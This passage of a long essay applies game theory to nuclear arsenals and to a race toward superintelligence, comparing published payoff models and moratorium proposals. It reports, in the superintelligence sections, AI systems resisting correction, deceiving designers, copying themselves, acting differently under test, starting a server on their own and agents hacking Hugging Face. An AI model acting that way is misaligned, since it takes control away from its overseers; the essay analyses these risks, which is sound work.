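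The payoffs from the first section show how the harm shrinks. Let *H* be the damage that a nuclear winter would do to a state. Let *q*₁ be the chance of one if the state keeps its arsenal, and *q*₀ the chance if it disarms alone. The abstainer still suffers from other people's wars, so the private harm of keeping the arsenal is only the difference:

*h* = (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *H*

With an *H* of 20, a *q*₁ of 3 per cent and a *q*₀ of 1 per cent, *h* is 0.4, so the example is still a prisoner's dilemma, even though the damage is ten times the loss from being the only one unarmed. If the state believes that its arsenal prevents wars, *q*₁ is smaller than *q*₀ and *h* is negative, which makes nuclear winter a reason to stay armed. Governments that trust deterrence and people who fear accidents can therefore agree entirely about the climate effects and still disagree about disarmament, because they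 disagree about whether *q*₁ is larger or smaller than *q*₀.

Others may not believe a state's threat to do something suicidal. Schelling argued that the state can instead threaten to let a crisis become dangerous enough that war might start without a deliberate decision. This threat works better the worse the war would be, but making it means accepting some risk of that war.

### What cuts the argument would justify

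Nuclear winter is a much better argument against large arsenals than against having any nuclear weapons. Sagan suggested in 1983 that a climatic catastrophe might become likely above a rough threshold somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads. Warheads beyond the number a state could fire without starving its own people add little to a credible threat, but they would add to the soot if a war started by mistake.

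In 2018 Joshua Pearce and David Denkenberger estimated how many nuclear warheads a country could fire without doing unacceptable damage to its own society. Even with assumptions favourable to the attacker, including no retaliation, they put the limit at 100. They thought that 100 were also enough to deter. A state that accepted both claims could cut its arsenal to about that number without waiting for a treaty. The second claim is more doubtful, because an enemy might destroy much of a small force before launch. A cautious government would therefore keep enough weapons for 100 to survive an attack, and put them on submarines.

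In practice, most cuts have been mutual. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and now has roughly 12,000, largely because Washington and Moscow negotiated treaties and retired old weapons after the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the nuclear winter studies had been a great stimulus to him, so the argument may have helped. In September 1991, George H. W. Bush unilaterally withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and from ships, and Gorbachev followed within weeks. Bush was mainly worried about who would control Soviet warheads as the Soviet Union broke up.

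If the United States cut its arsenal alone, much of the danger would also remain. If Russia attacked American cities, the fires there would produce the soot, however few missiles the United States had. An American cut protects Americans from the effects of their own strike and from a war that their own side starts by accident, but not from a Russian attack.

### The five questions

1. **Whom does the weapon harm?** Ignition would have killed everyone. Nuclear winter would fall on the whole world too, though unevenly, and the northern nuclear powers would be among the worst hit.

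2. **Does the harm come from making, holding or using the weapon?** It comes from exploding it. For ignition, a single test in the desert would have been enough, so a state could not have kept a tested bomb safely in reserve. Nuclear winter needs many burning cities, and so leaves deterrence intact.

3. **Can engineers remove the harm?** Physicists removed the fear of ignition by calculation, because the danger had never existed. Military planners could reduce the soot by using fewer weapons, or by keeping them away from cities, but nobody can test whether that would be enough.

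4. **Does the state have a substitute?** During the war the United States had no weapon of comparable power. Today a state with strong conventional forces could do without many of its warheads, but most nuclear powers see nothing else that deters a nuclear attack.

5. **Does a second builder add to the danger?** For ignition, the first test by anyone would have settled the matter, and a second builder would have added nothing. For nuclear winter, each arsenal adds targets, possible soot and another way for a war to begin.

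## Superintelligence that nobody can control

In 1942 some physicists feared that an atomic bomb would kill everyone, its makers included, until their calculations convinced them otherwise. Some AI researchers now make a similar claim about superintelligence, and no calculation has settled it. The best-known version is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its thesis, as Kraus (2025) gives it in a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. If that is right, a race to build one would have no winner, because whoever built it first would lose control of it.

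### How the builders would lose control

The argument starts from how companies make AI systems, which Yudkowsky and Soares say are "grown, not crafted". Engineers begin with billions of random numbers, called weights, and an automated process adjusts them until the outputs become useful, so nobody writes the system's behaviour line by line. The engineers can read all the numbers, but they cannot work out from them what the system will do in a new situation.

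Training rewards what a system does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains this with the book's comparison to evolution. Early humans who looked for energy-rich food survived more often, so people came to enjoy sugar. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, a system that learned to win human approval might have a goal that matched its makers' wishes only during training.

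Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that training AI systems to succeed will make them pursue their goals persistently. They give the example of o1, an OpenAI model that had to retrieve files by breaking into computers. The programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers, so the model found an open port, started the server itself and finished the job. A system can do this without being conscious, just as a chess program can defend its queen without having feelings.

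A system that persists in pursuing a goal is dangerous because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that a superintelligence would therefore have reason to resist correction and deceive its designers. It could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. They add that today's leading systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they do. Even without being hostile, a superintelligence could harm people by using resources they need.

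Humans would probably lose a conflict with a superintelligence. It could run many copies of itself, think faster than people and invent technologies nobody had foreseen. Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control a superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult.

The last step in the argument is that the builders could not learn from their mistakes if their methods failed on the first system strong enough to escape, because nobody would get a second try. They can safely study only weaker systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that methods that work on those will work on the stronger one.

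Rendall and colleagues accept most of this reasoning but draw a weaker conclusion, that none of these outcomes is certain and that governments should take the danger seriously even if they think it improbable. Yudkowsky, by contrast, once told a newspaper columnist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI.

### The objection from gradual progress

Kraus's main objection is that controlling a superintelligence may be easier than the book assumes, especially if progress is gradual. If there is no sudden jump from systems that engineers can study to ones that could kill everyone, engineers can use each generation to test and improve the next. They can also pause the process, look at the results and change the conditions, which nobody could do during evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people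 could not tell its good solutions from its bad ones. Kraus thinks this is too confident, because a system might be clever enough to help and still safe enough to use. He also doubts that a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions, would necessarily win, since companies could tighten security and use other AI systems to monitor it.

In his review, Kraus contrasted nuclear weapons, which descend from lethal explosives, with AI, which descends from "comparatively harmless chat assistants". That contrast has looked weaker since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of that attack as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. But the attack came to light and several organisations investigated it, which fits Kraus's expectation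 that visible trouble would alert people well before anyone built a superintelligence.

Kraus gives good reasons to doubt that control is certain to fail, but no assurance that it will succeed. A government that accepted his objection would put the chance of control above zero. The rest of this argument follows Yudkowsky and Soares in setting it at zero.

### A race without a prize

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued against seeing AI as an arms race before it was common to do so. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that people who fear a machine that will seize the world can try to build a safer one first or try to prevent anyone from building such machines. She thought the second response deserved more attention. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, an essay for TIME, Grace (2023) argued that AI is not an arms race, because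 one side can win an ordinary arms race by pulling ahead, whereas here the winner may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to people on thin ice who could all get across if they stepped carefully. One of them decides to sprint because he thinks someone else might, and that he can sprint more carefully.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) conceded that the companies really are racing, but argued that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly". If loss of control is certain, her argument becomes much stronger, and two states face the game below. The first number in each cell is the first state's payoff. The −10 is arbitrary, but it should be far worse than the −2 used in the first section for falling behind a rival.

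| | Second state restrains itself | Second state builds |
|---|---|---|
| **First state restrains itself** | 0, 0 | −10, −10 |
| **First state builds** | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

If its rival holds back, a state gets 0 by holding back too and −10 by building. If its rival builds, the state gets −10 either way. Restraint is therefore never worse than building, and it is much better when the rival also holds back. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant. A state in this game does not need a promise from its rival before it holds back.

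Although restraint is weakly dominant, both states building is also an equilibrium, because once one has built, the other gains nothing by holding back. But a state is indifferent only if it is certain that its rival will build. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth −10 × (1 − *p*) and building is worth −10, so restraint is better by 10*p*. Even if *p* is only 1 per cent, restraint is better by 0.1.

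Opponents of a moratorium object that it would benefit China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". But if nobody can control superintelligence, there is no advantage to hand over, since a Chinese company would lose control just as an American one would. Opponents who make this objection are really disputing the premise that control is impossible.

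A different problem arises even if the premise is true. Systems short of superintelligence are profitable and have military uses, and a state that keeps building collects those gains until the end. Suppose they are worth 0.5. Building then gives −9.5 whatever the rival does, and holding back alone still gives −10. This is a stag hunt, in which a state should build if it is more than 95 per cent sure that its rival will. Fatalism can therefore justify building even when everyone expects to lose. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has reportedly indicated that he is in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

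Other small effects favour restraint. Building is expensive, and a second builder probably brings the disaster closer. Roussel and colleagues find a further reason to pause while a rival races, in a game where a state can win safely. In their model, loss of control harms the developer and its rival alike, and when that harm is great enough, both states do best to pause, an outcome they call "Safe Harmony". The leading state can pause and still finish first, so its caution makes a safe finish more likely. This reason to pause disappears if present methods always fail, because a careful winner loses control too.

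### How far the likeness to 1969 goes

Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union to do the same, and a government that believed Yudkowsky and Soares could give up superintelligence in the same way. Its decision would rest more on avoiding harm to itself than Nixon's did, because most of his advisers saw little use for biological weapons, even safe ones. A superintelligence that stayed under control might be the most useful thing a state could own, so the danger would have to be reason enough to give it up.

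One difference is that the harm comes when a superintelligence is created. The Joint Chiefs could hope to keep biological weapons as a deterrent without ever releasing a germ. A state cannot keep a superintelligence this way if it escapes its makers as soon as it is capable enough. The state also cannot safely come close to building one, because nobody knows at what level of capability it would escape. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, which had a clear end point, a bomb that its makers could test.

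For that reason, governments would have to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Training sets the system's weights, and once it is finished, running the system may be enough to cause the harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, argues for acting this early. It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a limit that many models close to the frontier in 2025 had already exceeded. It would also ban research into better training methods. Nixon could keep a research programme as a hedge, but better training methods would bring a superintelligence within reach of anyone with enough chips.

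The other difference is that an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm a state that abstained as much as the state that built it. The United States, by contrast, survived two decades of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

This makes a rival's mistake more dangerous to everyone else. The people known to have died from the Soviet programme were mostly Soviet citizens, but if one government wrongly believes that it can control a superintelligence, everybody suffers from its error. Iklé's case for doing without inspections therefore fails here. He said that a government would lose nothing of value by giving up biological weapons, and the same is true of superintelligence. But the government would need to know what its rivals were doing more urgently than in any ordinary arms treaty.

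### The weakest link

Each player in this game has reason to hold back even if the others don't, but all of them must hold back for anyone to survive. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. If each farmer on an island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, whether the island floods depends on the lowest stretch, and raising any other stretch doesn't help.

The chance that everyone holds back depends heavily on how many programmes could build a superintelligence. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries. Most were nowhere near a superintelligence, but if all of them could build one, and each were 99 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all 72 did so would be a little under half. If each were 99.9 per cent likely to hold back, it would be 93 per cent.

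Honest disagreement about the danger makes this worse. Several developers may estimate it sincerely, some too high and some too low, and the one with the lowest estimate goes ahead. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". The least cautious developer decides for everyone, so the group can act recklessly even if none of its members is reckless.

A pause by the leader therefore only delays superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how far any of these developers is from superintelligence. The number of potential developers also grows over time, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has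 been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, after five years a limit on training would have to be some 240 times lower to have the same effect. Eventually, ordinary computers might be enough, and governments would have to worry about small groups as well as states and large firms.

So although weak dominance means that rivals do not have to be persuaded to match a sacrifice, someone still has to stop those who disagree about the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls AI development "a race to suicide" and argues that any government that understood the danger would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it. It also asks for monitoring and, as a last resort, military force against any government that did not understand the danger.

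In the payoffs above, a state that was sure its rival was about to build a superintelligence would accept almost any loss smaller than 10 to stop it. A rival that thought it could control the system would see any use of force only as an attack. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, though they think either might take the risk if the rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. Threats of force are therefore more credible against small groups and weak states than against the United States and China, the two countries most likely to build a superintelligence first.

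Safety research is different because one success can benefit everybody. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share any method that prevents it. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that block the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Acting at home, then abroad

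The moratorium proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ on how much a country should do before others agree. Scher and colleagues do not ask the United States to halt alone. Washington could start at once by tracking AI chips, assessing new models, getting the companies to share more with officials and setting up hotlines with Beijing. None of these steps would stop any training. Limits on training would come later, after the two governments had exchanged information and tested ways to verify how each uses its chips.

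The finished treaty is much stricter internationally than the Biological Weapons Convention. A member could not keep more than 16 advanced AI chips together outside a monitored facility. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Convention, and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Members could also take "Protective Actions" against countries that never signed, starting with sanctions and possibly escalating to sabotage or air strikes on data centres.

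Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, would start with limits inside the United States. His bill of 25 March, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), would stop the construction of new AI data centres until national safeguards are in place. According to w.media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026), it would also restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. The export clause would partly address the weakest-link problem by slowing developers who depend on American equipment.

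On 3 September 2026 Sanders announced a second bill, with the Texas congressman Greg Casar, that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Gizmodo reports that a federal committee would enforce the ban inside the United States and work with foreign governments on similar policies. According to Forkast, the bill had no number or list of cosponsors when he announced it. The G20 governments had just endorsed principles that advise against new regulators for AI. A domestic ban would stop some of the developers closest to superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues' estimate suggests that foreign governments would have only months to follow.

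ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* supports an international ban on superintelligence but opposes halting data centre construction in the United States alone. The campaign group gives two reasons: a halt would not prevent superintelligence, and it would amount to "unilateral disarmament". The first reason follows from the weakest-link problem. The second depends on data centres having uses other than building superintelligence. They also run ordinary AI, which has commercial and military value, and a state that stops building them gives that up. Scher and colleagues likewise admit that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their treaty. On Yudkowsky and Soares's premise, a state may lose nothing by giving up superintelligence itself, but it does lose something by giving up the AI development that leads to it, so it has the usual reasons to want other states to do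 the same.

### The five questions

1. **Whom does the weapon harm?** It harms everyone. The private harm of building is therefore only the difference that one more builder makes: 10 if nobody else would have built, and nothing if somebody else certainly would.

2. **Does the harm come from making, holding or using the weapon?** It comes from making it. A promise never to use a superintelligence would protect nobody, and a state could not hold one in reserve.

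3. **Can engineers remove the harm?** On the premise they cannot do it with present methods, and this is the point that critics dispute most. If they found a way, the main reason for restraint would go, and a controlled superintelligence would be extremely attractive to own.

4. **Does the state have a substitute?** It has existing AI and narrower systems, such as those for self-driving cars, which Scher and colleagues would continue to allow. These reduce the cost of restraint, but nothing a state owns would protect it from a superintelligence that somebody else had let loose.

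5. **Does a second builder add to the danger?** After the first superintelligence escapes, a second one hardly matters. Before that, each developer adds another chance that somebody will go ahead, and competition between them probably shortens the time left to prevent it.

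## What a chance of control does to the game

A state gains nothing by building a superintelligence that is certain to escape. If it has some chance of keeping control, it might win the race and dominate its rivals, or it might lose control and ruin everyone, including itself. Four models published between 2024 and 2026 address what a state should do when both outcomes are possible.

In all four models, a state prefers to hold back if the danger is great enough and it is sure that its rival will hold back too. The models differ on whether a state should hold back when its rival is already building. The answer depends mainly on whether a second project makes disaster more likely.

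### When building alone stops paying

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, answers an argument by the commentator Hunter Ash. Ash wrote that making a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action, so a state that has held back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival succeeds. He concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

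The post replaces this with a small set of payoffs. If nobody builds, each state gets 0. Winning the race with a superintelligence that stays under control is worth *W*, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth −*W*. The winner loses control with probability *q*, and then everyone gets *D*, a large negative number. If both states build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table uses *W* = 1 and *D* = −10.

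| | *q* = 5% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 20% | *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It builds alone | 0.45 | −0.1 | −1.2 | −4.5 |
| Both restrain themselves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| It alone restrains itself | −1.45 | −1.9 | −2.8 | −5.5 |
| Game | prisoner's dilemma | stag hunt | stag hunt | stag hunt |
| How sure of its rival's restraint a state must be to hold back | no certainty is enough | 90% | 40% | 10% |

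At 20 per cent, a lone builder has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 10, an average of −1.2. Building alone is worse than mutual restraint once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + |*D*|), which is about 9 per cent here. If doom were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1 per cent. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. In this example, 10 per cent is just enough to make the game a stag hunt, but a state would still have to be 90 per cent sure that its rival would hold back.

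If its rival builds, a state does better by building too, in every column of the table. The rival has already created the risk of doom, and joining the race replaces certain defeat with an even chance of victory. This advantage disappears only when *q* reaches 100 per cent, so restraint is weakly dominant only in the special case where loss of control is certain.

Building improves a state's prospects in the race by (1 − *q*)*W* whatever the rival does, because it turns a draw into a win or a defeat into a draw. It also adds an expected loss of *q*|*D*| from doom, but only if the rival holds back. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when *p* × *q*|*D*| is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*. The last row of the table follows from this rule.

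The post is correct that the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race, since nobody loses when both hold back. But Ash's worry about a rival that builds in secret remains. Suppose the harm from losing is 4 instead of 1. At a 20 per cent risk the game is still a stag hunt, but a state must now be about 63 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, up from 40 per cent, before holding back is its better choice. Fear of losing can therefore lead a state to build even when it would prefer that both hold back.

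A controlled superintelligence might also create new wealth, so the winner's gains need not all come from the loser. If the loser loses only half as much as the winner gains, and the risk of losing control is below about 2.4 per cent, both states would rather race than have neither build one. Game theorists call this a deadlock, and diplomats would have no agreement to look for.

### A cost that the rival has already caused

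*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, models a race between two countries in which exactly one develops artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from limiting risk. Because AGI arrives either way, restraint in this model means developing it more carefully.

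The country that develops the technology first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount *B*, which is still positive because it can adopt the technology later. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half.

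A country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better odds. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds *c* and a stag hunt if it is smaller. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2.

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 4 | *c* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 4 | −92 |
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 2 | −94 |
| It alone keeps to the baseline | 3 | 0 | −96 |

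Even when *c* is 100, a country whose rival has accelerated gets −94 if it accelerates too and −96 if it doesn't. It suffers the loss of 100 either way, so only the contest for first place affects its choice. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium however large the shared loss is.

That equilibrium is weaker than it sounds, though. A country holds back if the chance that its rival will do so is greater than the gain divided by *c*. This is 50 per cent at *c* = 4 but only 2 per cent at *c* = 100, where a country would have to be more than 98 per cent sure that its rival was racing before it joined in. (The rule has the same form as the one for the LessWrong post. There the gain is (1 − *q*)*W* and the shared cost is *q*|*D*|.)

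No value of *c* can make restraint dominant the way a large private harm can. For mutual restraint to be the only equilibrium in Abraham and colleagues' model, the careful country would have to be more likely to finish first, which they think is unrealistic. They do mention that small accidents caused by haste might bring this about, by provoking a public backlash that stalls the country in a hurry.

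### Profits along the way, and punishment

In a second version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any of an unlimited number of rounds, and each country earns returns from ordinary AI until it does. The two additions have opposite effects.

Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, so that on average nine rounds pass before it arrives. With the numbers above and *c* = 4, mutual restraint is stable in the single-round game. It is no longer stable if a country that races alone earns over about 0.22 more per round from ordinary AI than it would by holding back, because over nine rounds the extra income exceeds the net loss of 2 from racing alone. Commercial income can thus restore a prisoner's dilemma that the danger had removed.

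Punishment, by contrast, makes restraint easier to sustain, because someone who cheats gets better odds for only one round. If ordinary AI earns the same at either pace, a bargain backed by the threat of accelerating permanently holds when *c* exceeds the gain from acceleration multiplied by the chance of AGI per round. With a gain of 2 and a 10 per cent chance, *c* must exceed 0.2, compared with 2 in the single-round game.

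If the chance of AGI in the next round rises to 60 per cent, a cost of 1 is no longer enough to sustain the bargain. Agreement is therefore easiest while AGI is distant. The calculation also assumes that each country detects the other's cheating within one round, and Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment is useless without a way to detect cheating.

### Racing out of fear

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from what people who favour a race already assume, which is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. It argues that these same assumptions make the race so dangerous. It does not estimate the chance of losing control.

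If a superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, a state about to fall behind might attack its rival's data centres first. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be deadly to its makers if they lost control of it. Such a large military lead implies that AI is improving very fast, which leaves engineers little time to learn to control each new system. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

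(The payoff table printed in their paper gives a different game. It awards 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that builds alone, so holding back would be best whatever the rival did. With those two numbers exchanged, the table matches the text.)

They can avoid estimating the risk because they assume that states want only security. A state that gains nothing from dominating others has a *W* of 0, so the threshold *W*/(*W* + |*D*|) is 0. If it is sure its rival will hold back, any chance of doom is enough for it to hold back too.

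But a state that is unsure of its rival can easily be frightened into racing. In one of their examples, the United States is about to develop a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it stops, and it considers being at China's mercy no better than losing control. Stopping therefore looks riskier than building, so it builds. It would stop only if it thought China's chance was below 10 per cent.

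This result depends heavily on treating defeat as equal to extinction. If Washington thought Chinese domination was a third as bad as loss of control, and gave China the same 10 per cent chance of losing control, the expected loss from stopping would equal an 8 per cent chance of losing control, and Washington would stop. Arthur Compton reportedly preferred Nazi slavery to a chance of ending mankind, which is an extreme version of the same comparison.

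They think no promise between governments can change the payoffs when survival is at stake. They rely instead on verification, which doesn't change the payoffs but makes each side surer of what the other is doing. They expect it to work because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI development. That seems optimistic, since a superintelligence might develop gradually from commercial systems.

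Unlike war and loss of control, the concentration of power inside the winning country harms that country alone. It is the closest thing in this literature to a private harm. In the LessWrong example at 20 per cent, a private harm of more than 0.8 would make restraint the better choice even if the other side builds. But the people who decide whether to build might expect to hold that power themselves.

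### Four worlds

The model of Roussel and colleagues has four worlds, including Safe Harmony, in which both states do best to pause. A state either races, with a 15 per cent chance that its superintelligence escapes, or pauses, which makes development slower but completely safe. The payoff is 1 for a safe win and −*C* for every state in a catastrophe. In the harshest version, the loser of a safe race gets 0. A state's chance of winning depends on how far ahead it is and on technological uncertainty, σ. The larger σ is, the less a state improves its odds by being ahead or by neglecting safety.

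With σ = 0.1 and two evenly matched states, a state that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Their formulas then give these payoffs:

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| World | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |

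In Preemption both states race whatever the other does. Trust is a stag hunt. Mutual pausing becomes stable at a *C* of about 1.6. Pausing against a rival that races pays only from about 8.9, which is where Safe Harmony begins for evenly matched states. (One intermediate step printed in the appendix contains an error, but the final formulas are right, and working out the payoffs directly gives the same two figures.)

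The second figure is so high because pausing alone reduces the risk very little. When both states race, the chance of a catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one pauses, the other still wins 82 per cent of the time, and the chance of a catastrophe falls only to 12.3 per cent. Meanwhile the paused state's chance of a safe win drops from 42.5 to 18.2 per cent. Pausing alone therefore lowers its chance of a safe win by about 24 percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe by less than 3, so a catastrophe must be roughly nine times as bad as a safe win is good for pausing alone to be worthwhile.

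The remaining world, Subversion, occurs only when one state has a clear lead. Suppose that one state would win 90 per cent of the time if both chose the same policy, and that *C* is 2. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, its chances rise from 10 to 33 per cent, enough to justify the risk. The leader still prefers to pause, since racing would add little to a lead that large. If *C* rises above about 3.7, the laggard pauses as well. A safe pause becomes the only stable outcome at a much lower *C* than between equals, because the leader pauses whether or not the laggard does.

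Uncertainty and a smaller prize both favour restraint. With σ at 0.2, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 per cent of the winner's payoff, they fall instead to about 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas one state always wins, and a high σ mainly makes cutting corners less useful.

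A paused state can still win in this model, and when both states pause, one of them ends up with a superintelligence that is always under control. The pause is therefore a slow and careful race, much like the RAND baseline, rather than the halt that Roussel and colleagues argue for or the ban in the MIRI treaty. If a paused state could not win, it would never gain by pausing against a racer, however large *C* was, because the rival would still run the full 15 per cent risk. So the model supports careful development by a state that expects to keep a chance of winning, but it is much less informative about stopping altogether.

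### Does a second builder add to the danger?

The LessWrong post assumes that the first superintelligence will defeat any later one or prevent anyone from finishing another, so only the winner's system can cause doom. In a comment below the post, the author notes that harmony becomes possible over a range of risks if the loser's system can cause doom too.

Neither the post nor the other papers calculate this, but the example above can be extended to do so. Suppose each project has a 20 per cent risk of losing control, and either can cause doom by itself. If both states build, the chance that neither loses control is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, so the chance of doom is 36 per cent and each state's payoff is −3.6. A state that holds back while its rival builds still gets −2.8, so holding back is better. If only the winner's system can cause doom, each state gets −2.0 when both build, so building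 is better. The best choice for a state that is sure its rival will build therefore depends on whether the loser's system can also cause doom.

If the projects fail independently, restraint becomes dominant when *q* exceeds *W*/|*D*|, which is 10 per cent here. Mutual restraint is already stable from about 9 per cent, so the game is a stag hunt only between those two values, and trust hardly matters. If a second project adds some risk, but less than an independent one would, restraint is dominant when the extra chance of doom, multiplied by |*D*|, exceeds the gain from joining the race. At a 20 per cent risk that gain is 0.8, so the second builder has to raise the chance of doom from 20 to more than 28 per cent. The extra risk can come from the second system escaping or from competition making the leader careless.

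The models can be compared on one scale if winning is worth 1 more than the status quo, losing is worth 1 less, and a race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The figures show how bad a catastrophe must then be, as a multiple of the value of winning. In Abraham and colleagues' model, *x* is set at 0.18 to match the odds of a state that pauses alone in Roussel and colleagues' model.

| | Mutual restraint is stable from | Restraint against a builder pays from |
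|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | 5.7 | never |
| The same, if each project can cause doom | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Abraham and colleagues | 4.2 | never |
| Roussel and colleagues, evenly matched, σ = 0.1 | 4.2 | 18.7 |

The left-hand column hardly varies, so the claim that a dangerous enough race is not a prisoner's dilemma is fairly robust. The models differ in how much safer the world becomes when one of two builders stops, so the right-hand column varies enormously.

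The assumption that only the winner matters fits best with a sudden breakthrough, after which the first superintelligence can shut down its competitors. People who expect a decisive prize therefore have reason to think that a second builder adds little risk, so they are harder to persuade to hold back alone. If progress is gradual, two developers may both run dangerous systems for months, and either could have the accident. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, though nowhere near a catastrophe, shows that a developer can temporarily lose control of its systems without finishing first.

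A second builder probably adds some risk, if only by shortening the time for safety work. It is much harder to say whether it adds as much as 8 percentage points to a 20 percent risk. An increase that large is most likely in a close race, because both systems would then approach the dangerous level together. But a close race also gives each state the most reason to think it could win.

### Stopping first, stopping second

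All the calculations so far, apart from the repeated RAND game, have both states choosing once and at the same moment. Cooperation in a stag hunt becomes much easier if one state can stop in full view of the other. Take the example at 20 per cent, with only the winner's system mattering. Once the first state has stopped, its rival gets 0 by stopping too and −1.2 by building, so it stops. The first state can foresee this, so it expects 0 from stopping and −2 from building, which would lead to a race. It therefore stops. It needs to be only about 29 per cent sure that its rival reasons this way, compared with 40 per cent when both choose at once.

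*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg 2026) studies a version of the game that unfolds over time. Two firms advance a technology that may at any moment destroy both firms' profits for good. The model may also apply to countries. If each firm instantly sees the other stop, and both know that they are rational, the race ends. If news travels slowly, racing forever can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops cannot be sure its rival will follow in time. Trust in the rival's rationality matters as much. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

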